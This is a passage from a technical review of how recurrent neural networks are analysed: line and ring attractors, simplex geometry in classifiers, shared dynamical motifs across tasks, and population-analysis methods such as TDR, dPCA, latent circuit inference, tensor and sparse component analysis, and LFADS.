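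Nobody has a complete list of such modifiers for real English, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data changed J_inp. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" ranked high, as expected, but so did less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense because a review may award zero stars. A plane at right angles to the line attractor held 96.2% of the variance in the states that followed these words. The displacement into this plane faded within about 5 to 10 tokens, with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other.

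The first two principal components of the network's activity did not capture this plane. A review contains few modifiers and each acts only briefly, so they add little to the total variance. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the modifiers by looking for changes in how the network processes its input, which doesn't depend on variance. The 2019 plots correctly showed the running total but not how the network handles "not".

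They also tested whether the network needs these directions. At every step, they removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace, this time using three dimensions instead of two. The network still counted positive and negative words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled text. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

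The same subspace explained why the trained GRU began every review from a state far from the line. That starting state acted like the word "extremely", giving the first words of a review more weight. Removing the state's component in the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews. This drop is tiny, but it did not occur when a random plane was removed instead.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's most convincing check was to rebuild the mechanism in a simpler model whose every part has a known role. They extended the bag-of-words classifier with 400 modifier words, whose effects on later words fade exponentially, and with extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

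### From a line to a simplex

The dynamics of these networks probably stayed simple because the networks only had to output one number, even though their input was open-ended text. A network that only has to judge sentiment can discard every detail about the soup in a restaurant review except whether it was good. If so, the low dimension is mostly a result of the task and is little evidence about language, and a network that must give more detailed answers should need more dimensions.

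In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied networks with more than two classes. When networks sorted news articles into three topics, their states filled a triangle with one corner per topic. The word "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner, while most words barely moved it. The approximate fixed points filled a similar triangle, and two modes decayed slowly enough to last for a whole article. With four topics, the states of the LSTMs and GRUs formed a tetrahedron, and there were three slow modes. In general, N mutually exclusive classes gave a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron) of N − 1 dimensions. The sentiment line is the case N = 2.

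The missing dimension comes from the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 2) give the same result. The network therefore needs to store only the differences between scores, which takes two numbers for three classes. Geometrically, it doesn't need to represent the direction (1, 1, 1). Projecting the three score axes onto the plane perpendicular to that direction gives three directions 120 degrees apart, which point to the corners of the triangle.

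When labels are not exclusive, the total evidence matters too. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to label Reddit comments for admiration and approval separately, and the fixed points filled a square instead of a line. An artificial dataset with three independent labels gave a cube. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, which would need seven dimensions if treated as exclusive classes, but the network used only three because it stored one running total per label.

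Networks trained to predict ratings from one to five stars kept two running totals, one roughly tracking whether words were good or bad and the other how strong they were. "Okay" therefore counted as evidence for three stars, and "horrible" had an effect that repeating "poor" could not produce. Two dimensions is fewer than the four that five separate classes would suggest, but more than the one suggested by a single scale. The number depends on which quantities the network must accumulate to give its answer, and these can't be inferred from the format of the answer.

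In this case the training data did reveal them. Aitken and colleagues tabulated how often each word occurred in each class and applied a singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to the table. For star ratings, two components explained more than 95% of the variance, the same number of dimensions the networks used. But an analyst needs labelled classes to make this table.

With a stronger penalty on large weights, the tetrahedron for four news topics collapsed into a square. In 26 of 30 runs, sports and business, the two topics with the most strongly opposed word evidence, ended up at opposite corners. One architecture, the UGRNN, seemed to form a square even without the stronger penalty. Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether any of their fixed points were exact. This hardly matters for a classifier, because a state that barely drifts over the length of a document is good enough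 as a memory.

Their evidence for the N − 1 rule extends to ten classes in artificial data but only to four in real text. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, studied seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions for seven classes. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the same researchers report that GRUs and vanilla networks with 20 units needed four components to reach 95% of the variance, and LSTMs needed five. The number of components needed changed with the type of network and the sizes of its layers.

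The 2024 analysis also found separate fixed points rather than a continuous sheet. There were three to five stable points, along with saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. One GRU had only three stable points for seven kinds of request, although its final states still formed seven clusters. These requests are short ("What is the weather forecast for Garrison"), so the network may not need to hold a total for long, and the readout can act before the state settles.

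The simplex is therefore one solution among several. It keeps the classes as far apart as possible, but a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score. Seven readout directions spread evenly around a circle would do this in two dimensions, though with smaller margins, just as the pentagon in the first section fits five features into a plane. The count of four or five dimensions may also be too low, because a 95% variance threshold can miss important directions that are active only briefly, like those for "not".

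Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also tried a set of airline enquiries with 26 kinds of request, in which a single kind made up 74% of the enquiries. The tidy clusters broke down for the rare kinds. This is a concern for anyone hoping to use such geometry to find rare behaviour.

These results still support the broad reading, since the dimension stayed small when the task had few possible answers, but the exact rule does not extend far. Aitken and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,768 entries. If choosing the next word were treated as a classification task, the rule would require 32,767 dimensions, but their GRUs had only 256 units. They add that language modelling and translation can't be solved by adding up evidence alone, although networks that perform these tasks may do so as one part of their computation.

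## One recurrent network trained on many tasks

Each sentiment classifier performed one task, and Mante and colleagues' network had only two contexts. A network trained on many tasks could learn separate machinery for each one or reuse the same parts. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, using a network modelled on one that Yang and colleagues trained in 2019 to perform 20 tasks.

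### Clusters of units

Yang and colleagues took most of their tasks from animal experiments. In the simplest, the network received a direction on a circle and had to respond in that direction when a fixation signal turned off. "Anti" tasks required a response in the opposite direction. Other tasks involved remembering a direction, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, or deciding whether two stimuli matched. The network had 256 units. One of 20 "rule" inputs stayed on throughout each trial to indicate the task.

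For every unit and task, Yang and colleagues measured the variance of the unit's activity across stimuli. They grouped units with similar patterns of variance across the tasks and found about a dozen clusters. To find which tasks depended on a cluster, they set its output to zero. Without one cluster, for example, the network could no longer judge the first type of stimulus while ignoring the second, but it still performed the other decision tasks.

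The network also performed the delayed anti task when it received the rule input for the anti task, plus the rule input for the delayed task, minus the rule input for the simple task. Combining rule inputs this way failed for the matching tasks.

The clusters depended on how the network was built and trained. More than 80% of networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose activity can't be negative and has no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh units, or a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the minimum the clustering procedure allowed. Networks that learned tasks one after another, with a method that protected old weights, had less specialised units. Mante and colleagues' monkey recordings resembled these networks more closely. Clusters are not a reliable sign that a network performs many tasks. The lesions also did not show what each cluster computes.

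### Following a fixed point as the input changes

To find out, Driscoll and colleagues looked at the dynamics. They kept 15 of the tasks and simplified the stimuli, so that each direction θ with strength A entered the network as two numbers, A sin θ and A cos θ. There were two such stimulus channels (called modalities), one fixation input and 15 rule inputs, for a total of 20 numbers. Leaving out noise, the update was

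hₜ₊₁ = 0.8hₜ + 0.2σ(W_rec hₜ + W_in u + b)

where σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is the softplus function and u is the input.

Within a trial, u changes only between periods. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives the rule in the context period and a direction in the stimulus period, holds the direction through the memory period after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. Because u is constant within each period, the fixed-point search used on the sentiment networks also works here, with the input held at that period's u instead of at zero. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which includes the same 15 tasks, also gives these piecewise constant inputs as the reason fixed-point analysis is possible.

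In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the context input produced a stable fixed point at the centre of a ring of other fixed points. The state settled at the centre, and the stimulus then pushed it outwards in a direction that depended on θ. When the stimulus disappeared, the state moved to a nearby point on the ring and stayed there. This ring attractor is a line attractor bent into a circle, so a position on it can store an angle. The memory ring lay in directions that did not affect the output, which kept the network from responding early. When the fixation signal turned off, the network had a ring in directions that did affect the output.

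These could be two separate rings or one that had turned. Driscoll and colleagues mixed the two inputs,

u(α) = (1 − α)u_memory + αu_response

and searched for fixed points again each time they raised α by 0.05. They found a ring at every value and concluded that a single ring rotated as the input changed.

A one-unit example shows the two possible outcomes of such a test. Let the update be x → x + 0.1(x − x³ + u). With u = 0, there are stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Raising u to 0.3 moves the left-hand point smoothly from −1 to about −0.79. Just above u = 0.38, this point meets the unstable one and both vanish. At u = 0.4, the only fixed point is at about 1.16, so a state that was resting at the left-hand point moves there. This kind of qualitative change is called a bifurcation. Driscoll and colleagues counted a fixed point as shared between two inputs if it moved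 smoothly and kept roughly the same local dynamics, and as distinct if they found a bifurcation between the two inputs.

### Motifs shared between tasks

They define a dynamical motif as dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a particular computation and can recur in different tasks or task periods. Examples include attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. A network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring attractor to remember the response in both tasks. Its dynamics differed between the tasks during the earlier stimulus period, when the rule input shifted an unstable fixed point. The state then moved away from that point towards a different stable point in each task.

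Driscoll and colleagues calculated Yang's variance measure separately for each period of all 15 tasks. The network used similar groups of units in periods with similar demands. This gave them candidates for shared motifs, which they checked by interpolating between the rule inputs. Two tasks required the network to remember only which half of the circle a stimulus came from, and these shared a pair of point attractors, one for each half. Several tasks that required the exact direction shared a ring. When the network also had to remember a stimulus's strength, it used a plane of fixed points, which can store both direction and strength.

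Some tasks did not appear to share their dynamics. DelayAnti requires a delayed response in the direction opposite the stimulus, while ReactPro requires an immediate response in the same direction as the stimulus. Interpolating between their rules during the stimulus period produced a bifurcation, and the relevant fixed point jumped.

Networks almost ten times larger and trained without noise still shared motifs, so the sharing did not come from a shortage of units. In tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of task periods along directions that mixed many units, so the sharing did not require clusters of units either. Yang's method had missed these groupings because it looked for clusters one unit at a time.

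*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) analysed another network trained on 15 tasks from this family and again found a ring-like set of fixed points in MemoryPro while the fixation signal was on. But with the signal off, the states collapsed towards a single stable point, whereas in Driscoll and colleagues' single-task network the ring survived into the response period. The memory motif recurred, but networks may differ in how they use it to respond.

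### Lesions and transfer

Driscoll and colleagues switched off clusters of units in six example lesions. Removing a cluster associated with delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. The fixed points in the stimulus periods of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti barely moved, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated far enough to drive the output. Removing a cluster associated with anti stimuli left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged. Like Yang's lesions, these showed which tasks failed, but they also showed which step of the computation broke.

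If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should need only a new rule input to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and then trained only the weights from a new rule input. The networks learned MemoryAnti, although in a 256-unit network this meant training only 256 of roughly 70,000 parameters.

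They then varied the first stage of training, using five networks for each version. Training on just DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the anti response and the memory ring, worked about as well as training on all 14 other tasks. Learning was slow and variable after training on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which lack the anti response. Networks with no earlier training learned slowly or not at all.

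Some networks without the anti motif still learned MemoryAnti. The new rule input produced a stimulus-period fixed point distinct from the one for DelayPro, while the networks kept using the old memory ring. A rule input can therefore create new dynamics in a frozen network as well as select existing ones, so proving that a network has reused a motif requires checking its fixed points as well as showing successful transfer.

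When they held out each task in turn, transfer helped early in training on nearly every one. Final performance on two matching tasks with unusual dynamics, ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample, was worse than when a network could train all its weights on them. ReactAnti also had unusual dynamics but was easy to learn either way.

### How much inspection this took

Software found the fixed points and sorted the units, but Driscoll and colleagues made many of the decisions used to identify motifs from the results. They took the motifs' names from the task definitions. They used a clustering score to set the number of clusters, and for two of the six lesions they merged neighbouring clusters because the cut-off was arbitrary.

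They also had to judge which fixed point to follow, since several to hundreds of others could be moving through the state space at the same time. They usually followed the one closest to the state at the end of the period. For the two category tasks, they instead followed the closest unstable point because it seemed more relevant to the decision, though the closest stable point was also shared.

They also decided case by case how still a point had to be to count as fixed. They measured this with q = ½‖h − F(h, u)‖², and the accepted values ranged from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻³, the state can move by about 0.045 in one step, nearly 30 times the limit for the sentiment networks, though the scale of the activity may differ. Such a point can still be useful in a short trial, but it may not be a true fixed point.

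Even with better software, the interpolation test could not definitively show that two tasks have separate motifs, because a bifurcation on the straight path between two inputs does not rule out a smooth path elsewhere. Driscoll and colleagues say that checking every path is impractical. Two tasks could also have similar dynamics without sharing a fixed point.

Comparing networks automatically is difficult for a related reason. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the arrangement of fixed points varied much less across networks than the representations did, but its comparison required every network to have the same number of fixed points. Most networks trained on its three simple tasks met this requirement, which would be much harder to guarantee for networks with hundreds of fixed points.

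### Remembering pictures by their age

In the 15-task network, each stimulus was a few numbers. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024) used rendered images of three-dimensional objects. An image classifier turned each picture into a vector, and a recurrent network received the vectors for six pictures in sequence. In an N-back task, the network reports whether the current object matches the one N pictures earlier in location, category or identity. N could be 1, 2 or 3, which gave nine tasks. The networks scored above 90% on familiar objects seen from new angles but did much worse on new objects.

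Lei and colleagues considered three ways the network could keep the pictures apart:

- Fixed slots: each picture goes into its own subspace and stays there until the network needs it.
- Subspaces by age: the newest picture is in one subspace, the previous one in another, and every picture moves along when a new one arrives.
- Subspaces by age and object: pictures move as they age, but each has its own set of subspaces.

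Suppose a network stores items by age in a memory of three numbers, and each new item changes (a, b, c) to (new item, a, b). If the memory starts at (0, 0, 0) and the items are 5, 2 and 7, it becomes (5, 0, 0), then (2, 5, 0), then (7, 2, 5). For a 2-back task, the network always compares the first number with the third. A recurrent network can store items this way using the same update rule at every step, whereas with fixed slots it would also have to keep track of which slot to fill next.

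The evidence favoured storage by age. Lei and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read an object's properties from the network's state at the moment the object appeared. These classifiers worked poorly on later states, which counts against fixed slots, though they improved somewhat when the network had to recall the object. A classifier trained on the newest object at one position in the sequence worked almost equally well on the newest object at other positions, which counts against separate subspaces for each object.

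To see how a memory moves from one subspace to the next, they calculated the rotation that best aligned the classifiers before and after each step. The rotation that took one picture from age 1 to age 2 also worked for other pictures making that step, but not for the step from age 2 to age 3. In the three-number memory, too, moving a to b is a different operation from moving b to c, whatever the items are.

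A causal test gave a less clear result. Lei and colleagues pushed the network's state across a classifier's boundary on trials where the objects matched. The network became less likely to report a match, so it does use these directions. If the push had simply changed the remembered property, the network should have reported more non-matches. Instead, it gave the "no action" response more often, so the push may have damaged the memory rather than replaced its content.

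The results also give mixed evidence that tasks share parts of a network. A classifier trained on one task could read object properties during other tasks in plain recurrent networks, but mostly could not in GRUs and LSTMs. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs in every design they tried, including a gated one. The two findings may be compatible, because tasks could use similar dynamics in different subspaces, but an analyst can't assume that a direction found in one task will mean the same thing in another.

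Networks trained on several object properties also kept information about properties that the current task did not need, and classifiers could decode these with more than 85% accuracy. A list of variables based only on the current task would have omitted them.

### What the analyst has to supply

Both groups told the network which task it was performing. Driscoll and colleagues supplied one rule input per task, and Lei and colleagues used a six-digit code, with three digits for the object property and three for N. Both groups also needed these labels in their analysis to determine which trials to group together and which inputs to interpolate between. Driscoll and colleagues needed the inputs to stay constant long enough for a fixed point to be relevant, and they warn that their analysis may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs.

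The number of searches grows quickly even when all this is available. By a rough count from the task definitions, Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks have 22 distinct constant inputs without a stimulus. With eight directions per modality and a single strength, the periods with a stimulus add about 400 more. Nearly half of these come from three tasks that present both modalities at once, which gives 8 × 8 combinations per task. The number of searches grows roughly as the number of tasks times the number of stimulus conditions, and each additional independent input with eight possible values multiplies the number of stimulus conditions by eight.

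Testing which tasks share motifs takes more work because it involves pairs of tasks. With 19 intermediate inputs per pair, the number of additional searches for one type of period is

19 × S × T(T − 1)/2

Fifteen tasks with eight stimuli require 15,960 searches, and 100 tasks require 752,400. Each search also has to start from many different states. Driscoll and colleagues avoided most of this work by using the variance measure to choose promising pairs. A computer could run many more searches on a network of 256 units, but someone would still have to decide which fixed points matter in each search. A network that reads ordinary text receives a new input with every token and no rule input, so there is no obvious pair of constant inputs to interpolate between.

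## Analysis when the variables are not listed

The fixed-point searches in the previous section required labelled tasks. TDR and dPCA require the value of every relevant variable on every trial. When the list of variables is long or incomplete, these methods can fail without any sign in their output, and under superposition even a complete list is not enough.

### Too many combinations

dPCA's need for trials of every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because K yes-or-no variables have 2ᴷ combinations. For twenty variables, that is 1,048,576. At two seconds per trial, running each combination once would take 24 days without a break, and a single trial is not an average.

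A computer can run a million trials on an artificial network, but someone has to supply the inputs, which for a language model would be a million texts that differ only in the listed properties. Searching existing text would not provide all of them, because some combinations are too rare to find. If each of twenty features is present in 5% of passages, independently of the others, all twenty occur together in about one passage in 10²⁶.

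Real experiments run short of trials per condition long before they reach twenty variables. The dots task has only 72 conditions, but when Langdon and Engel (2025) reanalysed Mante and colleagues' recordings in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, they had to exclude 596 of the 1,402 units to keep only those with at least four correct trials in every condition.

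TDR avoids this problem by assuming that the variables' effects are additive. For twenty variables, its regression has 21 coefficients per unit, one for each variable and a constant. Adding a term for every pair of variables raises this to 211, and allowing every interaction brings it back to 1,048,576. TDR can therefore handle a long list if the interactions are small, but it cannot correct for a variable missing from the list.

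### A variable left off the list

Suppose a unit's activity h depends on a listed variable x and an unlisted variable z:

h = ax + bz + noise

Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise is unrelated to x. Because x has variance 1, a regression on x alone returns the average of h times x:

E[hx] = a E[x²] + b E[xz] = a + rb

More trials make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to a. If r is 0.5, a unit with a = 0 and b = 2 gets a coefficient of 1, so it appears to represent x even though it responds only to z.

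For a whole population, a and b are vectors, and TDR finds the direction a + rb. With a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and r = 0.5, this direction is (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from a. Its dot product is 1 with a and 0.5 with b, so an input that contains only z produces half the readout of an input that contains only x. A monitor that used this direction could raise a false alarm whenever z appeared alone. Testing it on more data with the same correlation might not reveal the problem, because z would rarely appear alone there either.

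With several omitted variables, the estimate becomes a + Σⱼ rⱼbⱼ. If every rⱼ is zero, the omitted variables only add noise. Experimenters can make every rⱼ zero for the stimuli they control, as Mante and colleagues did by combining every motion strength with every colour strength, but nobody can do this for all the unlisted properties of ordinary text. The same problem occurs in dPCA, as when the second square in Kobak and colleagues' dataset showed up as an interaction between the listed variables.

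### Interference with a complete list

Even if the analyst has the full list of features and knows the exact direction of each one, reading out feature 1 along its direction w₁ also picks up interference from the other active features. The size of this interference is easy to estimate if the directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions.

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. A random direction favours no coordinate, so each squared coordinate averages 1/m. If we choose axes so that w₁ lies along the first one, the dot product w₁ · wⱼ is just the first coordinate of wⱼ. It therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/m. When k other features are active at strength 1, their contributions are independent and their variances add, so the readout carries noise with a standard deviation of

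√(k/m)

For 50 other features in 1,000 dimensions, this is √0.05, or about 0.22.

That is smaller than a true signal of 1, but it still causes many false detections because the analyst has to check the whole list. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature passes about 1.3% of the time. If the list has 10,000 features, roughly 130 absent ones pass on each input, more than twice the number of active features. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes nearly all of these false detections but misses about a third of the active features.

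Averaging over many inputs gives a better estimate of each direction, but it can't reduce the noise in the readout for a single input, which comes from the other features active in that input. Real networks may have more or less noise than estimated here, because their directions need not be random.

### Fitting a circuit to the activity

Langdon and Engel set out to fix a different weakness of TDR, which is that its axes do not interact. It can show that motion and choice both appear in the activity, but it has no account of how motion affects choice. Their method, latent circuit inference, replaces the axes with a small recurrent network that has a node for each side of each variable, such as left motion and right motion:

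h ≈ Qg

dg/dt = −g + ReLU(w_rec g + w_in u)

y ≈ w_out g

Here h is the activity of the N recorded units and g is the activity of the n nodes. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have unit length, and column qᵢ is the population pattern that goes with node i. The vectors u and y are the inputs and outputs of the task. The fit adjusts Q and the three weight matrices together to minimise

Σ (‖h − Qg‖ + ‖y − w_out g‖)

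over all trials and time steps. The values of g come from running the circuit on the inputs, so the circuit has to perform the task and also reproduce the recorded activity.

Langdon and Engel first tested this on a network whose weights they could inspect. It had 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. They trained it on a version of the dots task in which the context cue disappeared before the dots came on. The network had six inputs (two for context, two for motion and two for colour) and two outputs, one per choice. The latent circuit had eight nodes, one for each input and output, and explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on held-out trials.

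The fitted circuit was easy to interpret. The nodes for left motion and green excited the left-choice node, and those for right motion and red excited the right-choice node. Each context node inhibited the sensory nodes irrelevant in that context.

To test whether any small circuit would need this wiring to perform the task, Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity across trial conditions and fitted new circuits. The new circuits still performed the task, but their wiring matched the original circuit's less closely, so the activity had constrained the original wiring.

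They also looked for the circuit in the network's own weights, which the fit had not used. If the network's state stays in the subspace spanned by the columns of Q, and its units are above the ReLU threshold, substituting h = Qg into the network's update rule gives

QᵀW_rec Q = w_rec

where W_rec is the full matrix of recurrent weights. The relation is only approximate in practice, because the fit is imperfect and the task visits a limited set of states. The correlation between the two sides was 0.89.

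### Perturbing the network

The same relation shows how to change a single connection of the latent circuit by changing the full network's weights. To strengthen the connection from node j to node i by ε, one adds ε qᵢqⱼᵀ to W_rec. Since the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, Qᵀ(qᵢqⱼᵀ)Q has a 1 in row i, column j, and zeros everywhere else. The change therefore alters only that latent connection, although it may affect all 2,500 recurrent weights of the 50-unit network.

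Langdon and Engel used this to weaken the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. The latent circuit predicted that colour would begin to influence choices on motion trials, and it did in the full network. They then weakened the connection from the red node to the right-choice node, and both the circuit and the network made fewer rightward choices on colour trials.

Another experiment compared the circuit's motion axis with the direction found by an ordinary decoder, a linear regression that predicted motion strength from the activity. Along the decoder's direction, motion looked equally strong in both contexts, much as it had in the TDR plots of the monkey data. But pushing the network's state along that direction barely changed its choices, while a push of the same size along the circuit's motion axis clearly shifted them. The network carried irrelevant motion that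 a decoder could read but that had little effect on behaviour. Decoding accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a network uses a direction.

Langdon and Engel found the same result across 200 networks trained from different starting weights. They fitted 100 circuits to each network, and the ten best fits for any one network agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their connections. The wiring varied about four times as much between networks as between fits to the same network. It fell into three clusters, but circuits in all three suppressed the irrelevant input. The networks also had the selection vector that Mante and colleagues described, which Langdon and Engel regard as a local linear description of the same inhibitory circuit.

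### The monkey recordings again

Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to the prefrontal recordings and found axes along which irrelevant evidence was suppressed in both monkeys, contrary to the 2013 analysis. When they set the recurrent weights to zero, so that the nodes could not affect one another, they found different axes with less suppression. The data therefore contain both kinds of axis, and the question is which kind affects the monkey's choice.

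They could not perturb the monkeys' neurons to find out, so they looked at errors on trials where motion and colour favoured opposite choices. Suppression was weaker on these error trials than on correct ones, which fits the idea that the monkeys erred because the irrelevant evidence influenced their choices. This evidence is useful but only correlational, and the circuit's subspace captured just 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other.

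The model also can't settle whether context changes the inputs to prefrontal cortex or the dynamics within it. It receives the same motion and colour inputs in both contexts, so any suppression must come from its own connections. This model can't test whether the evidence had already weakened before reaching prefrontal cortex, a possibility that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' models left open.

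Latent circuit inference also needs nearly as much information about the task as TDR does. The analyst must supply the strength and timing of every input on every trial, the outputs, and the number of nodes. Before fitting, Langdon and Engel connected each input to its own node, which is how the nodes got their names. Because the model predicts each trial from its inputs, it might not need trials for every combination of inputs. But an unlisted variable has no node, and its effects can show up in the nodes of variables it correlates with. A language model's inputs and outputs are also recorded, but they are tokens, and the variables an auditor cares about are represented somewhere between them.

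### Assumptions in place of labels

Other methods need fewer labels because they assume something about the form of the activity. Tensor component analysis (TCA) arranges the data in a three-way array of neurons, time steps and trials, and approximates each entry as

X(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ wᵣ(n) bᵣ(t) aᵣ(k)

Each component r has a fixed pattern across neurons, wᵣ, and a fixed time course, bᵣ. Only its strength, aᵣ, can change from trial to trial. In *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony in multiple functional components*, four such components accounted for about half the variance of 6,445 response histograms from the cerebellum. One peaked 200 milliseconds after the cue and was strongest when the animal responded correctly. Another peaked at 100 milliseconds and was strongest on false alarms. The researchers had already sorted the conditions on the array's third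 axis by cue and response, so the analysis still relied on labels.

Assuming fixed patterns is also restrictive. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024) argue in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* that a fixed low-dimensional subspace can miss structure such as neural sequences, and they propose a more flexible version of TCA.

Sparse component analysis (SCA) makes a different bet, that separate computations are active at different times. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity with Sparse Component Analysis*, put the recorded states in the rows of a matrix X and minimise

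‖X − XUV‖² + λₛ‖XU‖₁ + λₒ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

leaving out a weighting of the time steps. U turns each state into a few factors, and V rebuilds the state from them. The second term adds up the absolute values of the factors, which favours factors that are often near zero, and the third keeps the rows of V close to perpendicular.

If one factor is active first and another later, the two factor values are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and their absolute values add up to 1 at each moment. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees explains the data equally well, but both absolute values are then about 0.71 at each moment and add up to 1.41. The penalty therefore selects the original axes. This fails when the two factors overlap for more than about 58% of their duration, because the sparsest solution then has one factor for what the two share and another for their difference.

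In recordings from monkeys reaching for targets, SCA without any labels separated activity related to preparing a reach, carrying it out and holding the arm in place. dPCA, which had the reach direction as a label, mixed the three. The label was correct, but it did not distinguish between these computations.

Zimnik and colleagues also applied SCA to a tanh network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks, in which most units took part in many tasks. One factor followed the relevant stimulus whichever channel it came through. Another followed the network's decision, with opposite values in MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, and a third changed abruptly at the signal to respond. SCA found these factors with much less computation than a search for fixed points would need. People still had to name the factors by comparing them with the known tasks, and Zimnik and colleagues say such interpretations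 need further experiments.

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues (2018) presented in *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders*, assumes that a dynamical system generates the activity. As *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* sets out, one network reads a whole trial of spikes and infers a starting state g₀ and, optionally, inputs uₜ. A recurrent network then produces the rest:

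gₜ = F(gₜ₋₁, uₜ)

A linear map turns gₜ into a few factors, and the factors determine each neuron's firing rate. Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to the recorded spikes. The inputs don't need labels, but Pandarinath and colleagues require them to be much simpler than the activity, because otherwise the inputs alone could explain it.

A model can reproduce the spikes even if its F is wrong. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath, 2022) simulated neurons driven by a known three-dimensional system and fitted models of this kind to them. Models built on GRUs needed ten dimensions to reconstruct the activity as well as a three-dimensional neural ODE, a model that uses a separate network to compute the rate of change of the state. The true states explained 94% of the variance in the states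 inferred by the neural ODE, but only 69% in those inferred by the best GRU model, which had 50 dimensions. The GRU models reproduced the firing rates partly with dynamics that did not exist in the original system.

The analyst of an artificial network can record the state exactly and already has F, so LFADS would mostly replace a known rule with an approximate one. That would be worthwhile only if the approximation were much easier to understand.

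### More variables than dimensions

None of these results recovers more variables than the state has dimensions. Latent circuit inference cannot do so because it requires the columns of Q to be perpendicular. SCA's penalty also favors perpendicular directions, and Zimnik and colleagues say their method looks for fewer dimensions than there are neurons. When they removed the penalty and asked for too many factors, SCA split outward and return reaches into largely separate factors, even though other measurements showed that the two shared many dimensions. A method that allows overlapping directions needs another way to prevent such splitting.

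LFADS could in principle infer variables that a single recorded state does not reveal, just as successive positions of a pendulum reveal its velocity. Versteeg and colleagues did not test this, because they always simulated at least as many neurons as the system had dimensions.

TCA has no such limit in theory, even with two neurons. Suppose there are R components, R time steps and R trials. Write the time courses as the columns of a matrix B and the trial strengths as the columns of A. The activity of each neuron is then a matrix of time steps by trials:

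X₁ = BD₁Aᵀ and X₂ = BD₂Aᵀ

The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the two neurons' weights for each component. Multiplying one by the inverse of the other removes A:

X₁X₂⁻¹ = B(D₁D₂⁻¹)B⁻¹

The eigenvectors of this product are the time courses. The method works if the time courses are linearly independent, the trial strengths are too, and the ratio of the two neurons' weights differs for every component. It could then recover ten components from two neurons. But it requires whole trials with little noise, and each component must follow exactly the same time course on every trial, which doesn't happen with ordinary text.

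An analyst can also use sparsity to find the variables. If two sensors record three sources and only one source is active at a time, a plot of one sensor against the other shows points on three lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one source. Researchers in signal separation also use the name sparse component analysis, but for methods that use this pattern to find more sources than sensors. *A mixture model with a reference-based automatic selection of components for disease classification from protein and/or gene expression levels* cites work that extracted more than two components from two mixed chemical spectra. Its own method assumes that each gene or spectral peak belongs to at most two components. With 50 features active at once, as in the interference example, the points no longer fall on a few lines, and an analyst needs a method that can separate many overlapping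 directions in each state. Sparse autoencoders attempt this for language models. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* applies the same kind of dictionary learning to neural recordings, and its method recovered the known features of a synthetic dataset.

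## Small recurrent networks that must remember more than they have room for

The three-number memory in the section on multitask networks stored one item in each number, sorted by age. A two-number memory would have to fit three ages into a plane, so their directions would overlap even if all the items were of the same kind. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) call this temporal superposition and study it in networks small enough to draw. Their model has an update rule, which standard sparse autoencoders lack, and more features than dimensions, a case that population analysis usually assumes does not occur.

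### One input, many directions

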